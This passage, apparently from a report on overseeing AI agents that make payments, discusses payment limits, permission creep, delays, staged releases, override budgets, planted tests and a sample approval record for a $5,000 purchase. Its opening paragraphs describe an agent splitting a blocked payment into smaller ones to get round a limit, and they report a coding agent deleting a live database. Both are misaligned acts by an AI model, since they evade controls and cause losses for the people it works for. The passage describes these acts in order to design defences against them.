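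An agent blocked by a hard limit from sending $5,000 might send ten payments of $500 instead, so the limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. ESMA similarly requires trading firms to apply their limits both to a whole order and to the smaller orders that software splits it into.

Limits also tend to loosen over time. Wang and colleagues describe how users of AI agents click "always allow" to avoid further prompts, and no product they examined had a principled way to tighten permissions again. They link the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to permissions that were too broad for the task. An expiry date on every limit increase would help, but people would have to renew the increases they still need.

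### Waiting, or releasing less

A delay gives people time to understand the risk and to escape pressure from a seller. The FCA's trial of a 15-second delay and its review of the 24-hour cooling-off period offer little evidence that people use the time this way.

A wait probably helps most when someone uses it to find something out. During a two-hour hold, a colleague could phone the supplier, or the underwriter could look at new documents. If no one does anything but wait, Andy may just come back and sign. The seller can also use the time to send reminders. AWS recommends that an operation normally stay blocked if no reviewer responds in time, so that silence doesn't count as approval. The drawback is that some good deals expire, including any lens that another buyer takes first.

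Releasing only part of the money at first reduces the average loss even if nobody's judgement improves. Suppose the lens purchase has a 30% chance of failure. Paying the full $900 at once would then lose Andy $270 on average. If he instead pays $300 first and $600 after a carrier collects the parcel, and half of all failures are discovered before the second payment, his average loss falls to $180.

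Staged payments fail against a dealer who forges the shipping record or who behaves well until the larger payment arrives. An honest dealer may also refuse to prepare an order on a deposit, or charge more to do so. No experiment seems to have tested staged payments by AI agents, but the Citigroup accident offers some indirect support. The bank's software sent its orders to market gradually, so automatic controls had time to suspend many of them.

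Reversible payments have a similar advantage. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends using an action's impact and reversibility to decide whether an agent may take it alone, must report it or needs approval first. Under that approach, a refundable hotel booking would need less scrutiny than a non-refundable one at the same price. The refundable room usually costs more, so the buyer in effect pays extra for the option to cancel.

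### Budgets, reviews and planted tests

A company can limit how many refusals each person may override in a month. This override budget keeps overrides rare and caps the damage one careless approver can do. If each person may make two overrides a month of at most $5,000 each, nobody can lose more than $10,000 a month this way. The trading rule on repeated strategies works similarly, but there seems to be no direct evidence on budgets for payment approvals.

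Override budgets could easily backfire. An employee who has used both of the month's overrides by the tenth can't make an urgent, legitimate payment on the twentieth, and may borrow a colleague's allowance or persuade somebody to raise the limit. A budget should therefore also count changes to limits, which Citigroup's traders made hundreds of times without approval.

Reviewing overrides afterwards can show whether the people making them can tell good payments from bad ones, though it can't recover the money. AWS recommends recording who reviewed each request, when they received it and when they answered, and looking for patterns that suggest fatigue. The trading guidance on AFM's website calls for firms to count how often each control stops an order and to use the figures when they revise their limits.

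Random checks find few mistakes when bad requests are rare. With the conventional prompt, the company approves about 909 of its 1,000 requests, including 11 bad ones. An auditor who checks 50 approved requests at random will find, on average, fewer than one bad one. Reviewing every override is more practical, as long as overrides stay rare. The auditor should also review refusals that nobody overrode, because otherwise the company never learns how many good payments it refused.

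Planted tests solve part of this problem because the company knows the right answer beforehand. Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons among real bags, which measures screeners' attention and makes apparent threats less rare. If the company adds 30 fake bad requests to its 1,000 real ones, the share of requests that deserve refusal rises from 2% to almost 5%. At about half a minute each, the extra requests add roughly 17 minutes of reviewing time.

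Thirty tests are much more informative about a team than about one person. Someone who approves 12 of the 30 has a measured unsafe approval rate of 40%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. If the tests look too much alike, people also learn to recognise them. Employees should know that the company runs these tests, and the software must stop each fake payment even when somebody approves it. If a manager uses the results only to punish people, approvers will probably refuse anything unusual.

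### A record for a $5,000 override

The invented record below shows several of these controls used together. Andy is now buying for his employer, and an underwriter has declined to cover a $5,000 purchase of replacement pumps.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Job and agreement | Job 2217, with the agreement's hash | Ties the approval to one exact deal, so nobody can reuse it for another |
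| Original instruction | "Two replacement pumps, delivered by 18 December, $5,000 at most" | Lets approvers compare the purchase with Andy's own words |
| Payment | $5,000 to the supplier's account ending 4417 | Shows what the payment software will do, not the agent's description of it |
| Possible loss | "If this fails, the company loses up to $5,000" | States the risk in money |
| Reason for refusal | The supplier changed its bank account eight days ago | Gives approvers something to check |
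| Chance of failure | 5 of 25 similar jobs failed | Puts the average loss at $1,000, which approvers can weigh against the benefit |
| Missing evidence | No written confirmation of the new account from the supplier's bank | Keeps a gap from looking like a clean result |
| Reason for override | The production line stops on 18 December, and other suppliers need three weeks | Shows why the case is exceptional |
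| Verification | A risk officer phoned the supplier on the number in last year's contract | Adds evidence from outside the agent and the screen |
| Authorisation | The operations director, who may commit up to $10,000 | Shows that the signer has authority over this amount |
| Release | $1,500 now and $3,500 when the carrier collects the pumps | Leaves money to save if the deal goes wrong early |
| Expiry and budget | Lapses at 5 p.m. today; first of the director's two overrides this month | Prevents a single exception from becoming a standing permission |
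| Who bears the loss | The company, not Andy or the director personally | Settles the question before anyone has a reason to argue |
| Times | Shown at 2:02 p.m., signed at 2:09 p.m. | Reveals approvals that took only seconds |
| Later review | Internal audit on 15 January, whether or not the pumps arrive | Judges the decision by what people knew, not by how it turned out |

Few people would read all fifteen fields before every payment, so the approval screen should show the possible loss, the reason for refusal, the chance of failure and the missing evidence directly above the buttons, with the rest one click away. The company should reserve the full record for large or irreversible payments, since the risk officer's phone call alone could cost more than a $12 insurance policy.

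Under the standard in *Quantifying Trust*, software could already fill in the job, the agreement and the payment. The standard's designers would have to add the reason and the chance of failure to the underwriter's message, and store a copy of the approval screen with the signature.
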